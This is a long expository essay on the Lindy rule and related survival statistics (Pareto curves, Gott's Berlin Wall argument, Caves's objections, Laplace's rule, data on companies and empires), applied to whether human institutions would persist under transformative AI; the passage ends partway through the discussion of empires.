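# The Lindy rule as a guide to which human institutions and behaviours will persist, and its limits under transformative AI

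## What the Lindy rule says and where it came from

People who use the Lindy rule predict that something will last longer because it has already lasted a long time. They apply it to books, technologies, religions, customs and institutions. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Ord (2023) introduces the rule by asking which book we should expect to go out of print first, one that has been in print for three years or one that has been in print for three hundred. Most people would pick the younger book, and anyone who picks it based only on its age is using the Lindy rule.

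The rule relies on the Lindy effect, a statistical pattern in which expected remaining life rises with age for some classes of things. Ord notes that researchers have confirmed the effect for certain categories and not for others. Some people now use the rule to argue that old human institutions and habits will outlive advanced AI. People have used the name "Lindy" for several rather different claims, so judging that argument requires knowing which one they are making.

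### Comedians, collected works and books

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians gathered at night to discuss their work. Albert Goldman described their theories in *The New Republic* in June 1964, under the title "Lindy's Law". In a common retelling, the comedians reckoned that a show two weeks old would run for two more weeks, and a show two years old for two more years.

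What Goldman reported was close to the opposite. The comedians' theory was that a performer has a fixed stock of material and that television uses it up. Parker (2021), in *Does the Lindy effect apply to law?*, quotes the main passage: a comedian who takes on a weekly or monthly programme has only a slight chance of surviving the first season, while one who sticks to "specials" and "guest shots" may last as long as Ed Wynn, a performer with a famously long career. On this theory heavy past exposure is a bad sign. (Parker's own gloss makes life expectancy "directly proportional" to exposure, which the quoted passage contradicts.)

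The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot adopted the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) but reversed the idea. He wrote that however large a person's collected works are so far, the person will on average go on to produce the same amount again, so that when the output stops, it stops at "precisely half of its promise". Parker takes this to show that the show-business regulars were wrong. Ord is more cautious and says it is unclear whether Goldman or the people in the delicatessen were describing the same principle. It seems fairly clear from the passage above that they were not. Mandelbrot's version counted works rather than years, and a person's output has to end when the person dies, so it was not yet a rule about institutions.

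Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist who had left a career in finance, removed that limit in *Antifragile* (2012). *The Surprising Truth* (Taleb, 2012), a piece adapted from the book, divides things into perishable and non-perishable. A perishable thing has less time ahead of it with every day it lives. According to insurers' tables, a man of 40 can expect about 44 more years, and a man of 41 a little over 43. For a non-perishable thing, such as a technology or a book, each further day may mean a longer life ahead. If a book has been in print for 40 years, Taleb expects it to last another 40, and if it survives a further decade, he expects another 50.

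Taleb adds that every year without extinction "doubles the additional life expectancy", but this does not follow from his own rule. Under that rule, a book aged 40 has 40 years to go and a book aged 41 has 41, so each year of survival adds one year, and the figure takes 40 years to double. If it doubled annually, the book would have about 41,000 years left at age 50. Perhaps Taleb was thinking of the expected age at which the book goes out of print, which does rise by two years for each year survived (from 80 to 82 in this case). The sentence has still been widely repeated. Parker quotes it without comment, as does BBC Future's 2019 essay *A simple rule for predicting the future*, which gives the correct arithmetic a few lines later.

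### Survival curves and hazard rates

Suppose eighty taverns have each been open for one year. Forty of them last to two years, twenty to four, ten to eight and five to sixteen.

The *survival curve* is the share of taverns still open at each age: all of them at one year, half at two, a quarter at four and an eighth at eight. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a tavern still open at a given age closes. It takes one year for half of the one-year-old taverns to close, two years for half of the two-year-olds, and four years for half of the four-year-olds. So the hazard rate roughly halves each time the taverns' age doubles.

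The *median* remaining life is the time it takes for half of a group to close. In this example, it is one year for taverns aged one and four years for taverns aged four. The *mean* is the total of all the remaining years divided by the number of taverns. If the longest-lived of the eighty taverns stayed open for 800 years more than it otherwise would have, the mean would rise by ten years and the median would stay the same. This difference matters when forecasting institutions, because a few of them last an extremely long time and can greatly raise the mean.

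*The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) compares how the hazard rate changes with age for people, radioactive atoms and technologies. The rate rises with age for people. It is constant for a radioactive atom, so one that has lasted a million years is as likely to decay tomorrow as one of the same isotope formed this morning. Cook takes the rate for technologies to fall in proportion to age, as it does for the taverns. Only a falling rate of this general kind makes long survival so far a sign of long survival to come.

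### Does it matter whether a thing is perishable?

Ord argues that Taleb's boundary between perishable and non-perishable things, probably the best-known part of his account, is in the wrong place. Many insects, frogs, rodents and grasses produce great numbers of young, most of which die early. An individual that survives this stage has better prospects than a newborn, so these species show the Lindy effect over much of their lifespan, even though they are as perishable as we are. Taleb also suggests that a thing needs some informational component to count as non-perishable. But buildings can show the effect without being noticeably informational, while humans do not show it even though they carry a genetic code that helps to repair damage. In Ord's view, humans may be set apart more by a hazard rate that climbs exponentially in later years than by a hard upper limit on life.

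Forecasting the future of universities, for example, therefore requires looking at how past universities ended and at what ages, since knowing that a university does not physically decay is not enough.

A related disagreement concerns what long survival is evidence of. "Antifragile" is Taleb's word for things that grow stronger under shocks, and he treats long survival as a sign of robustness. Ord shows that the Lindy effect can appear without anything growing stronger. Suppose half of the taverns stand on bad corners and half on good ones, and no landlord ever improves anything. The badly placed taverns close first, so a tavern that has lasted thirty years is probably on a good corner. Our estimate of its prospects has risen, although the tavern is no sturdier than when it opened. Ord finds that the effect can occur even when each thing is becoming *more* likely to fail, provided the things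 differed enough in fragility at the start. Taleb partly concedes the point when he writes, in *The Surprising Truth*, that the technologies prone to ageing "are already dead".

Age sometimes helps a thing last, because people look after what is old. BBC Future applies the rule to London and bets that the keep of the Tower of London, then 941 years old, will outlast the Shard, a skyscraper eleven times as tall and about a decade old. This is partly because people attach meaning to a city's old buildings and pay to maintain them. Within days of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, donors had pledged over a billion euros to rebuild it, and BBC Future doubts that the Shard would have attracted similar pledges.

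The distinction between these explanations matters because they lead to different predictions when conditions change. A building that people love may attract new funding after a disaster, but a tavern that lasted because of its location is at risk of closing once the road moves, however old it is.

### The broad claim and the narrow one

The *broad* claim is that remaining life rises with age, and the *narrow* claim is that it equals age. Taleb's example of the book fits the narrow claim, but Ord points to a footnote in *Antifragile* where Taleb officially commits himself only to the broad one and treats equality as a special case.

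The gap between the two is large. Suppose one custom is 300 years old and another 3,000. If the younger can expect another 50 years and the older another 60, the broad claim is true of them, and the narrow claim is wildly false. Someone with evidence only for the broad claim can therefore rank patterns by their prospects but cannot put a date on any of them. (A *pattern* here is any institution, custom or recurrent behaviour whose persistence someone wants to forecast.)

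The narrow claim has two versions. Mandelbrot's concerns the mean, since he wrote of what happens "on the average". Iddo Eliazar's, set out in 2017, concerns the median. Ord shows that the two cannot both hold for the same class of things, because if the median remaining life always equals age, the mean is infinite. The median version is more useful for forecasting. The *Lindy estimate* takes a thing's present age as the median of its remaining life, which gives a 300-year-old custom an even chance of lasting another 300 years.

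Cook applies this estimate only when the thing's age is all you know. Ord similarly says it may be the best available estimate when age is the only relevant information, but that other methods tend to do better as we learn more about how things of that kind end. Taleb accepts this too. He writes in *The Surprising Truth* that if he learns a 40-year-old man has terminal pancreatic cancer, he will stop using the ordinary insurance tables. When someone at a conference thought he was predicting just 20 more years for the World Wide Web, then about 20 years old, Taleb answered that the rule is a "noisy estimator" that should work on average but not in every case. Taleb (2019), speaking at Google, added that it does not work for all domains.

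The age of a thing also depends on how one describes it. Taleb says the effect holds at any level of description, so a car may count as a "box on wheels", which includes carriages, or as one particular red convertible. Ord disagrees and gives radioactive isotopes as a counterexample. Together they show the Lindy effect, because the short-lived ones disappear first, but no single isotope shows it. Even if Taleb were right, the freedom to choose a description would be a problem for forecasters. Printed newspapers are a few centuries old, but if they are described as "reading documents", they go back to Mesopotamian tablets. A forecaster who wants a pattern to last can nearly always find a description broad enough to make it ancient, but can then predict very little about the form it will take.

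### What Taleb predicted, and why people apply the rule to AI

Most of Taleb's own examples are everyday objects. In *The future will not be cool*, an extract from *Antifragile*, Taleb (2012) complains that people imagine the future by adding new inventions to the present, and recommends subtracting whatever is fragile instead. He then describes an evening out in which he will walk to a restaurant (tavernas go back at least 2,500 years) in shoes much like those found on a man who died in the Alps 5,300 years ago. He will sit on a chair, a kind of furniture at least 3,000 years old, and drink wine, which people have made for 6,000 years. Taleb thinks someone in 1950 picturing the same dinner would have imagined synthetic space suits, nutrition pills and conversation by screen.

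It is a good corrective to a certain kind of futurism, but it is weak evidence because Taleb assembled the list by looking for old things. A Roman guest at the same table would notice the missing oil lamps and dining couches. A fair test would start from everything in use at some past date and count how much of it is left.

Taleb does not forecast from age alone either. In *The World in 2036*, a set of predictions for *The Economist*, Taleb (2010) wrote that anything fragile at the time would have broken by 2036, and that the top-down nation-state would be "only cosmetically alive". Nation-states were then a couple of centuries old, so the Lindy rule would have given them an even chance of lasting a couple of centuries more. Taleb gave them 26 years because he judged them fragile. The forecast still has a decade to run, but whether or not it comes true, it shows that the rule's main advocate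 sets age aside when he thinks he has better information.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes economy and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Lindy rule appeals to people wondering what such AI would leave unchanged because it requires only an age, not a theory of how AI will develop, and detailed theories of the technological future have a poor reputation. *Futurists have their heads in the clouds*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, calls Robin Hanson's forecast that civilization will consist mostly of uploaded minds within roughly a century "a terribly bad prediction". In *The Surprising Truth*, Taleb advises against expecting a long-lived practice or religion to stop merely because one cannot see the reason for it. The oldest patterns, including the pursuit of status, have also survived both the agricultural and industrial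 revolutions, which looks like the right sort of test of whether they would survive transformative AI.

But plenty of old things have not lasted. In *The present will not be recognizable*, the blogger aphyr responds to Taleb's dinner example by pointing out that before industrialization in the late 1700s, the vast majority of people grew their own food or had some part in providing it. Farming was by then around ten thousand years old, so a Lindy estimate made in 1750 would have given even odds that most people would still work the land in another ten thousand years. In the industrial countries, they stopped within about two hundred. Foraging, which was far older, had earlier given way to farming. People kept drinking wine and sitting on chairs throughout, but no one in 1750 could have worked out from age that these habits would last and that most people would stop farming.

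## Turning an age into a probability of survival

The Lindy estimate gives only a median, but people asking about transformative AI usually want a probability, such as the chance that a custom will still exist in 50 years. Calculating that from an age requires a whole survival curve. The usual choice is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the hazard rate is inversely proportional to age.

### The Pareto formula

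Suppose a pattern aged t has a hazard rate of α/t, where α (alpha) is a fixed positive number. Its chance of lasting at least y more years is then

(t / (t + y))^α

The chance of surviving any period is e raised to minus the total hazard over that period. Adding up the hazard rate, α/t, from age t to age t + y gives α times the natural logarithm of (t + y)/t, so the chance of survival is (t/(t + y))^α. Doubling α doubles the hazard rate at every age. The taverns in the previous section had α = 1, since half of the one-year-olds reached two and half of the two-year-olds reached four.

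Writing is roughly 5,000 years old, the United States is 250, and the World Trade Organization is about 30. With α = 1, the chance of another 50 years is 5,000/5,050 for writing, 250/300 for the United States and 30/80 for the WTO. Other values of α give different answers:

| Present age | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 250 years | 91% | 83% | 69% |
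| 30 years | 61% | 38% | 14% |

The choice of α greatly affects the forecast for the WTO but barely changes the one for writing. When the forecast period y is short compared with the age t, the chance of ending is roughly α times y/t, or about 1% times α for writing. A sceptic who thinks 99% is too high for some ancient pattern would need an α of about 70 to bring it down to 50%, so they have to argue that the curve itself is wrong.

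(Authors differ on what α refers to. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply the effect to signs of extraterrestrial technology and use the letter for the exponent of the probability density, so their α is one higher than the α here.)

### Why the mean and the median disagree

Setting the formula equal to one half gives a median remaining life of t × (2^(1/α) − 1). This equals t when α = 1, which is the Lindy estimate, and about 0.41t when α = 2.

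The mean remaining life is the area under the survival curve from the present age onwards. It equals t/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, so with α = 2 the mean equals the present age. No single α does this for both the median and the mean. For a 300-year-old custom, α = 1 gives a median remaining life of 300 years and an infinite mean, while α = 2 gives a median of 124 years and a mean of 300.

A large group of customs that are all 100 years old, with α = 1, shows why the mean is infinite. Half of them reach 200, so the first century ahead adds at least 50 years to the group's average. A quarter reach 400, so the 200 years between those ages add at least another 50. Every further doubling of age does the same, and there are infinitely many doublings.

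Ord does not regard this as a fatal objection, since people observe only particular lifetimes, never an infinite mean. The more serious worry is that the mean then depends entirely on lifetimes far longer than any on record, which some new cause of ending might cut short. The median is much less sensitive to this. But in many cases the effect may hold only within a limited range of ages, so Ord also advises caution when the starting age is very large, as it is for the patterns people most like to apply the rule to.

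### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The best-known argument that α is 1 comes from J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) describes visiting the Berlin Wall on holiday in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would stand. He knew little about East–West relations and had not come to see the Wall go up or come down, so it seemed reasonable to treat his visit as a random moment in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half.

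At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

Gott published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the assumption that our position is not special, which Gott extended from places to times. The paper uses 95% confidence instead of 50%, which gives a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For our species, taken to be 200,000 years old, the range is 5,100 years to 7.8 million years. For the Wall in 1969, it would have been about 75 days to 312 years. Gott's argument also gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that the future will be at least Y times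 as long as the past, which is the Pareto formula with α = 1.

Gott would not use the argument at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, who defend much of Gott's reasoning, explain the problem in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006). They imagine a tour bus that takes visitors to a geyser just as it starts to erupt and leaves a few minutes later. The visitors learn nothing about how long eruptions last, because they would have seen the same few minutes whether the eruption was short or long. If the bus instead happened to pass a geyser that had been erupting for a few minutes, that would be some evidence that eruptions are short.

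This restriction is a problem for forecasts about AI. Someone who asks how long office work will last, because AI has begun to do it, has not chosen a random moment. This is like visiting the Berlin Wall in November 1989 because of the crowds on the news. The Wall was then 28 years old, and the formula would have given it an even chance of still standing in 2017.

Gott anticipates the objection that computers and genetic engineering make the present special. *A grim reckoning* argues that most people live in populous centuries, which produce many discoveries, and that anyone who expects a discovery to give humanity a billion-year future should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" This answers people who expect technology to prolong the life of the species, but not those who expect it to end a particular institution.

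### Calibrated and inaccurate

Ord explains why Gott's argument seems to work just as well for people, even though they do not show the Lindy effect once they are past infancy.

Suppose that on each of a person's birthdays, a friend guesses that the person will live as many more years as they have already lived. If the person dies at 80, the guesses made before 40 were too low and those made after 40 were too high. For any other lifespan, the guesses likewise switch from too low to too high at the midpoint. The Lindy estimate is therefore always *calibrated* in the sense that, across a whole population, half of all such guesses are too low and half are too high, whatever the survival curve looks like.

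The individual guesses are terrible, however. The friend gave a one-year-old one more year and a 79-year-old another 79, and over the 80 years the average error was 40 years. An ordinary life table is also calibrated and does far better. The true median, read off the survival curve at the person's present age, is the estimate with the smallest average error, and it equals the Lindy estimate only if the curve is Pareto with α = 1. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that the rule suits any particular case. (Gott's results for Broadway plays and world leaders, which come up in the next section, need reading with this in mind.)

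### Caves's criticism

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's argument stops working once you know the age. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) accepts that if you come across something in progress and have no idea when it started, you are equally likely to be at any point in its life. But Gott knew when the Wall had gone up, so Caves argues that the random timing of his visit had no bearing on the forecast. In Caves's view, Gott should have started with what he already believed about how long such things last, ruled out lifetimes shorter than the present age, and rescaled the probabilities of the rest.

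If a 30-minute timer has been ticking for 20 minutes, Gott's formula gives it an even chance of ticking for at least 20 more, although anyone who knows the timer's length knows it will stop in ten. The formula would also give a woman on her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150.

Gott has also stated the argument using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. He starts by assuming almost nothing about the total lifetime T, so that every order of magnitude is equally likely (a probability density proportional to 1/T). He then multiplies this density by another 1/T, because the longer a thing lasts, the less likely a visitor is to find it at exactly the age of eight. The result is a density proportional to 1/T², which gives the α = 1 curve.

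In a follow-up paper, Caves (2008) objects that a visitor is also more likely to come across a long-lived thing, because it exists at more moments. This adds a factor of T, which cancels the factor Gott applied. To get Gott's forecasts, one has to start with a density of 1/T², which Caves thinks is reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale.

Human institutions have time scales, because the people who run them and the people who are loyal to them turn over within a generation or a lifetime. Caves uses the example of *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's formula gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years and a 20% chance of lasting another 492. If an established journal instead faces a constant hazard rate, with an average of 60 years remaining, the chances are 13% and about 0.03%. If the hazard rate falls with age, but more slowly than in the Lindy case,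 they are 31% and 3%. Caves does not insist on any of these models. Still, an institution's chance of surviving another century or more can vary severalfold with the assumed survival curve, which its age alone does not determine.

Colleagues and students in Caves's department owned 24 dogs, six of them over ten years old. Caves also offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of those six that it would not reach twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's formula, Gott would have won $3,000 on average. Gott told Physics World, in *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), that the bet was biased and that "I don't do bets." By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

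Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the formula applies to a randomly chosen dog, or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest ones, which are "special by definition". Gott expected the 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24. This is probably true, but the restriction makes the formula much less useful to a forecaster. People who apply the Lindy rule to religion or the pursuit of status have picked those patterns because they are old, which makes them comparable to the oldest dogs. Their forecasts might still be right, since institutions may not age as dogs do, but they need evidence about institutions to support that.

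Gott's other replies are stronger. He has always accepted that records of how similar things ended can give a narrower range. For Bill Clinton's remaining time as president in May 1993, the formula gave 3 to 4,953 days, while the constitutional rules combined with the history of earlier presidents gave 226 to 2,796 days. The formula is for cases without such records, like the lifetime of an intelligent species. Gott starts from the 1/T density because the thing's time scale is unknown, not because he believes it has none.

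Monton and Kierland add that Caves's cancellation does not always occur. If your initial beliefs are about the things that exist *now*, you have already allowed for long-lived things being easier to come across, and should not do so again. In their example, you know only that one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. You would hardly be surprised if the first stopped while you watched, but you would think you had been extraordinarily lucky to see the second stop.

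Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, would refuse to say even that much without data on geysers. Monton and Kierland find this position consistent but hard to keep up in practice, and I suspect most readers will agree.

They end up defending a weaker claim than Gott's formula. They hold that in many circumstances a longer past should make us expect a longer future, by an amount that depends on what else we know. A couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than one married for weeks, but nobody should give a minute-old marriage even odds of ending within the next minute. This is the broad claim from the previous section, and it cannot by itself justify figures like 83% or 99%.

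### Laplace's rule of succession

Another, much older route to α = 1 comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In the early 19th century, he asked for the chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow, given that it has risen on each of the n days so far. He compared this to drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each one back. If every mix is equally likely to begin with and the first n balls are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2).

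Applying the rule repeatedly gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m balls are also white. When m equals n, this is slightly over one half, so the median length of the remaining run is about n, which is the Lindy estimate in discrete steps.

Laplace's rule counts discrete trials, but institutions persist continuously, so the result depends on how their age is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the result approaches one half. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit, which gives a pattern that has lasted t years a t/(t + y) chance of lasting y more,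 so α = 1 again.

The rule works poorly for young things. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Laplace's rule gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first time step, and so typically overestimates the probability of such events. The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, mocked Gott's formula on similar grounds. The iPhone was then about three weeks old, so the formula gave it an even chance of being gone in another three weeks. Weatherson offered to bet on the iPhone, which Apple still sells.

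Sevilla and Erdil accept that their version has this fault too, and that it performs worst when the period of observation is short and we have good reason to expect a long wait. The 38% for the WTO above is an example. Governments that set up an organization by treaty usually expect it to last more than a few years, so a forecaster should give the WTO a higher probability of survival.

### Age as evidence and age as a cause

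The mix of balls in Laplace's urn never changes, so the chance of drawing a black one is the same every time. Yet the longer the run of white balls, the longer we should expect it to continue. Ord shows that the same is true in continuous time.

Suppose a pattern has a constant but unknown hazard rate k. For a given k, the chance of surviving to age t is e^(−kt). If all values of k between 0 and some maximum K are equally likely, the average of these chances is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which quickly approaches 1/(Kt) as t grows. To get the chance that a pattern of age t survives to age t + y, we divide the value at t + y by the value at t. K cancels, which leaves t/(t + y). So uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough to produce the Pareto curve with α = 1, at least for patterns that have already lasted a while.

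The taverns on good and bad corners show how the estimated risk of closing can fall with age. Suppose a tavern on a bad corner has a 10% chance of closing each year, one on a good corner has a 1% chance, and there are equal numbers of each. A new tavern on an unknown corner then has a 5.5% chance of closing in its first year. After 30 years, about 4% of the bad-corner taverns are still open, compared with 74% of the good-corner ones, so a survivor has about a 95% chance of being on a good corner. Its chance of closing in the next year is therefore 1.5%. Each tavern's own risk has stayed the same throughout, which is why Ord says the change is "in the observer, not in the object being observed."

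In this example the effect eventually stops, because no tavern has less than a 1% chance of closing. Once nearly all the survivors are on good corners, a 200-year-old tavern has the same prospects as a 100-year-old one. Ord finds that, in general, the effect can continue indefinitely only if hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. Giving a 5,000-year-old pattern a 99% chance of lasting another 50 years means believing that its hazard rate is about 0.02% a year. That requires confidence that nothing keeps the rate above this level, as a new hazard might.

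Ord then allows each thing to become *more* likely to fail as it ages. If the hazard rate is k times t^β, with k again unknown and uniformly distributed, the long-run curve is Pareto with α = β + 1. Suppose every tavern's hazard rate is four times as high at age 40 as it was at age 10. Then β is 1 and α is 2, and the mean remaining life of an old tavern equals its age, even though every tavern is steadily deteriorating. This is because a tavern's survival is evidence that it was sturdy to begin with, which raises its expected remaining life by more than the wear reduces it. The result fails if the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life.

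Ord describes another mechanism, proposed by Taleb. Everything starts with the same level of health, which then drifts up or down at random, and a thing ends when its health falls below some minimum. This gives α = 1/2, so the median remaining life is three times the present age. This is a very strong Lindy effect, but again survival does not make a thing stronger, because its health is as likely to fall tomorrow as to rise. A long past is evidence only that its health is probably some way above the minimum now.

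An institution that learns from crises and one that has merely been lucky in its circumstances can thus have the same age and the same survival curve. People still tend to assume a cause for long survival. Gott supports the formula with the Seven Wonders of the Ancient World: of the five still standing when the list was made, the pyramids were by far the oldest, and only they survive. Monton and Kierland suspect that this example persuades us because we attribute the pyramids' age to their solid construction, and then expect the construction to last. That is sensible reasoning, but it predicts survival from the construction rather than the age. An institution may have lasted because of some fact about the economy around it, and such facts can change much faster than a stone pyramid decays.

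### How old is work?

All of these formulas need a value for t, and the forecaster's choice of description can matter more than anything else in the calculation. A person with an office job is one example. The start dates below are rough assumptions, and historians could dispute each one.

| Description | Assumed age | Chance of 50 more years, α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work to get what they need | 200,000 years | 99.98% | 99.95% |
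| Some people work for wages | 3,800 years | 99% | 97% |
| Most workers in industrial countries live on wages | 200 years | 80% | 64% |
| Large numbers of people work in offices | 150 years | 75% | 56% |
| Most office work happens at a computer | 40 years | 44% | 20% |

(Hammurabi's code, from about 3,800 years ago, set daily rates for hired labourers.)

The same person fits all five descriptions, but the chance of survival ranges from near-certainty to less than even depending on which one is used. Mistakes about dates matter much less. If mass office work is really 200 years old, its chance rises only from 75% to 80%. A high chance for "work" is no reassurance about wages or offices, because work in the widest sense would survive even if everyone gave up paid employment and grew their own food.

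A mixture can show the Lindy effect when none of its parts does, as with Ord's radioactive isotopes or a group of different animal species. This counts against Taleb's view that the effect holds at every level of description, which would let a forecaster use the rule for office jobs as confidently as for work in general. Even if older occupations as a whole turned out to be safer, the risk to clerical work might not fall with each decade it survives. Showing that it does would require evidence about clerical work or things very like it.

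Weatherson found a further difficulty with descriptions that overlap. Suppose one play has been running for 40 weeks and another for 10. Gott's formula gives them chances of 80% and 50% of still running ten weeks from now. But "both plays are running" has also been true for ten weeks, so it gets 50% too. That would mean the older play is certain to be running if the newer one is. If the two were independent, the chance for both would be 40%. Commenters on the post objected that the formula applies only to things about which we know nothing else, and that we do know more about a combination of two plays. That seems right, but many institutions are also combinations. "The modern university" combines teaching, research, degrees and a campus, and its chance of surviving intact is lower than that of its youngest part unless the parts all survive or end together.

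A forecaster can guard against most of this by writing down a precise claim before calculating anything. "Wage labour will survive" is so vague that it could hardly turn out false. A testable version is "In 2076, more than half of British adults aged 25 to 54 will get most of their income from wages", which names a place, a date, a group of people and a threshold. Someone in 2076 could check it without asking the forecaster what it meant.

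The start date has to use the same threshold as the end date. If the pattern counts as over when the share drops below half, it began when the share first rose above half, even if Babylonian landowners were hiring labourers long before that. The forecaster should also decide in advance whether a pattern that survives only in name counts. Someone forecasting the future of monarchy should say whether a king with no power counts, because the answer changes both the age and the chance of being wrong. The description should then stay fixed. If a forecaster predicts that the office job will survive and it disappears, pointing out that people are still working replaces the original forecast with a different one.

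## Checking whether older institutions end less often

The Pareto curve is an assumption about how things end, and we have enough dates to check it for some kinds of institution. If companies show the Lindy effect, old companies should disappear at a lower yearly rate than young ones. Researchers have run this check on companies, empires, states and constitutions. In most of these classes, age is a poor guide to how soon a member will end, and among premodern states, young ones seem to have been the least likely to end.

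### Gott's plays and world leaders

The best-known test is Gott's own. As Ord reports, Gott took the 44 plays running on Broadway on the day the *Nature* paper appeared in 1993 and the 313 heads of state and government then in power. He calculated a 95% range for how much longer each would run or stay in power, based on how long they had already done so. By 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within their ranges. Gott counts 94% of the leaders as leaving power within theirs, assuming that the few still in office would not stay past their 100th birthdays.

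However, the ranges are very wide, and for a president four years into the job, the range is from 37 more days to 156 more years. The ranges would also have been about right if old plays had been no safer than new ones, as with the birthday guesses in the previous section. Gott got a similar figure, 96%, from actuarial tables for people.

A test of the Lindy effect has to compare the rates at which old and young things end. We cannot tell from Gott's tally whether plays that had been running for five years in 1993 closed at a lower rate over the following months than plays that had been running for five weeks.

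### Drawing a survival curve from records

To make that comparison, a researcher picks a class of institutions, decides what counts as beginning and ending, and collects dates for as many members as possible, including those that failed quickly. Some members will still exist when the records stop. Statisticians call these *censored* because we know only that they lasted at least until then.

The *Kaplan–Meier* estimate gives the chance of surviving to a certain age by multiplying the survival rates at each age up to that point, with each rate based only on the institutions under observation at that age. Suppose 100 taverns open and 20 close within a year. Of the 80 survivors, 30 opened too recently for us to have observed their second year, and 10 of the other 50 close during it. The survival rate is 80% in the first year (80 of 100) and 80% in the second (40 of 50), so the estimated chance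 of surviving two years is 64%. Excluding the 30 recent taverns would have given 57% (40 of 70), and counting them as closed would have given 40% (40 of 100).

The opposite problem arises at the start of the records. If a tavern was already 30 years old when the records began, we cannot use it to estimate how likely taverns are to close in their first 30 years, because we would never have heard of it had it closed by then. It should count only among taverns aged 30 and over.

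The usual next step is to plot the survival curve on a scale where each halving takes up the same vertical distance. A constant hazard rate then gives a straight line. The line flattens if the hazard rate falls with age and gets steeper if the rate rises.

A hazard rate that falls with age supports the broad Lindy claim that older institutions end less often, but it does not show that present age is a good estimate of remaining life. On a Pareto curve, the hazard rate halves when age doubles. Researchers often fit a more flexible curve, the *Weibull distribution*, in which the hazard rate is proportional to age raised to the power κ − 1. The rate falls with age if κ (kappa) is less than 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is more than 1. With κ = 1/2, the rate falls, but age must quadruple for it to halve.

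### Where age makes little difference: companies, empires and reigns

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It counts a company as born when it first reported sales in Compustat, a financial database, and as dead when it stopped. The hazard rate was roughly constant with age. About half of the companies disappeared within any period of about ten years, whether they had been publicly traded for five years or thirty, and this held across business sectors.

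Daepp and colleagues estimated a half-life of 7 years using only companies that began and ended within the records. Their estimate rose to between 10 and 12 years when they included the thousands that still existed at the end of the records, whose full lifespans were unknown.

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%, so most were not failures. A forecaster who wants to know whether a factory or a brand will survive would need different data. The births are also unusual, because companies have usually been in business for some time before they sell shares to the public. Daepp and colleagues cite earlier studies of American manufacturing plants and of Argentine and Irish newspapers, which found that the youngest were the most likely to close. Another study they cite, of West German businesses, found a safe period just after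 founding, probably while the starting capital lasted. So age may well help to predict whether a new business will end before an established one, but be of little help in predicting which of two established businesses will end first.

The constant rate cannot hold for every company at every age. It implies that about one company in 22,000 reaches age 100, and that even with 100 million companies in the world, none should reach 200. Yet several in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. The risk may fall at great ages, or a few firms may have been much safer from the start, but sixty years of records are not enough to tell which.

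British data suggest a similar half-life. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) describes a study of 1,513 UK companies, 19 of which survived for 70 years after a change in accounting law in 1948. If the hazard rate was constant, the half-life was 11 years, but one survival figure is not enough to establish that the rate was constant.

Empires last much longer than companies, but their age seems no more useful for predicting how much longer they will last. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* describes a 2011 paper by Samuel Arbesman on 41 ancient empires, which lasted 220 years on average. Arbesman found that their lifetimes roughly fit an exponential distribution, the pattern expected if an empire's chance of ending in any given year stays the same as it ages.

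Discover reprints the data, so we can check this by counting. Eighteen of the 41 empires ended within a century. Eight of the remaining 23 (35%) ended in the second century, 6 of the remaining 15 (40%) in the third, and 5 of the remaining 9 (56%) in the fourth. A Pareto curve with α = 1 would give 50%, 33% and 25%. With so few empires, I would not read much into the apparent rise, but there is no sign of the fall that the Lindy rule predicts.

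Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, very close to the median of 207 for an exponential distribution with the same mean. Their lifespans also did not differ significantly from the exponential curve in a statistical test, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti had set the curve's one parameter from the same data.

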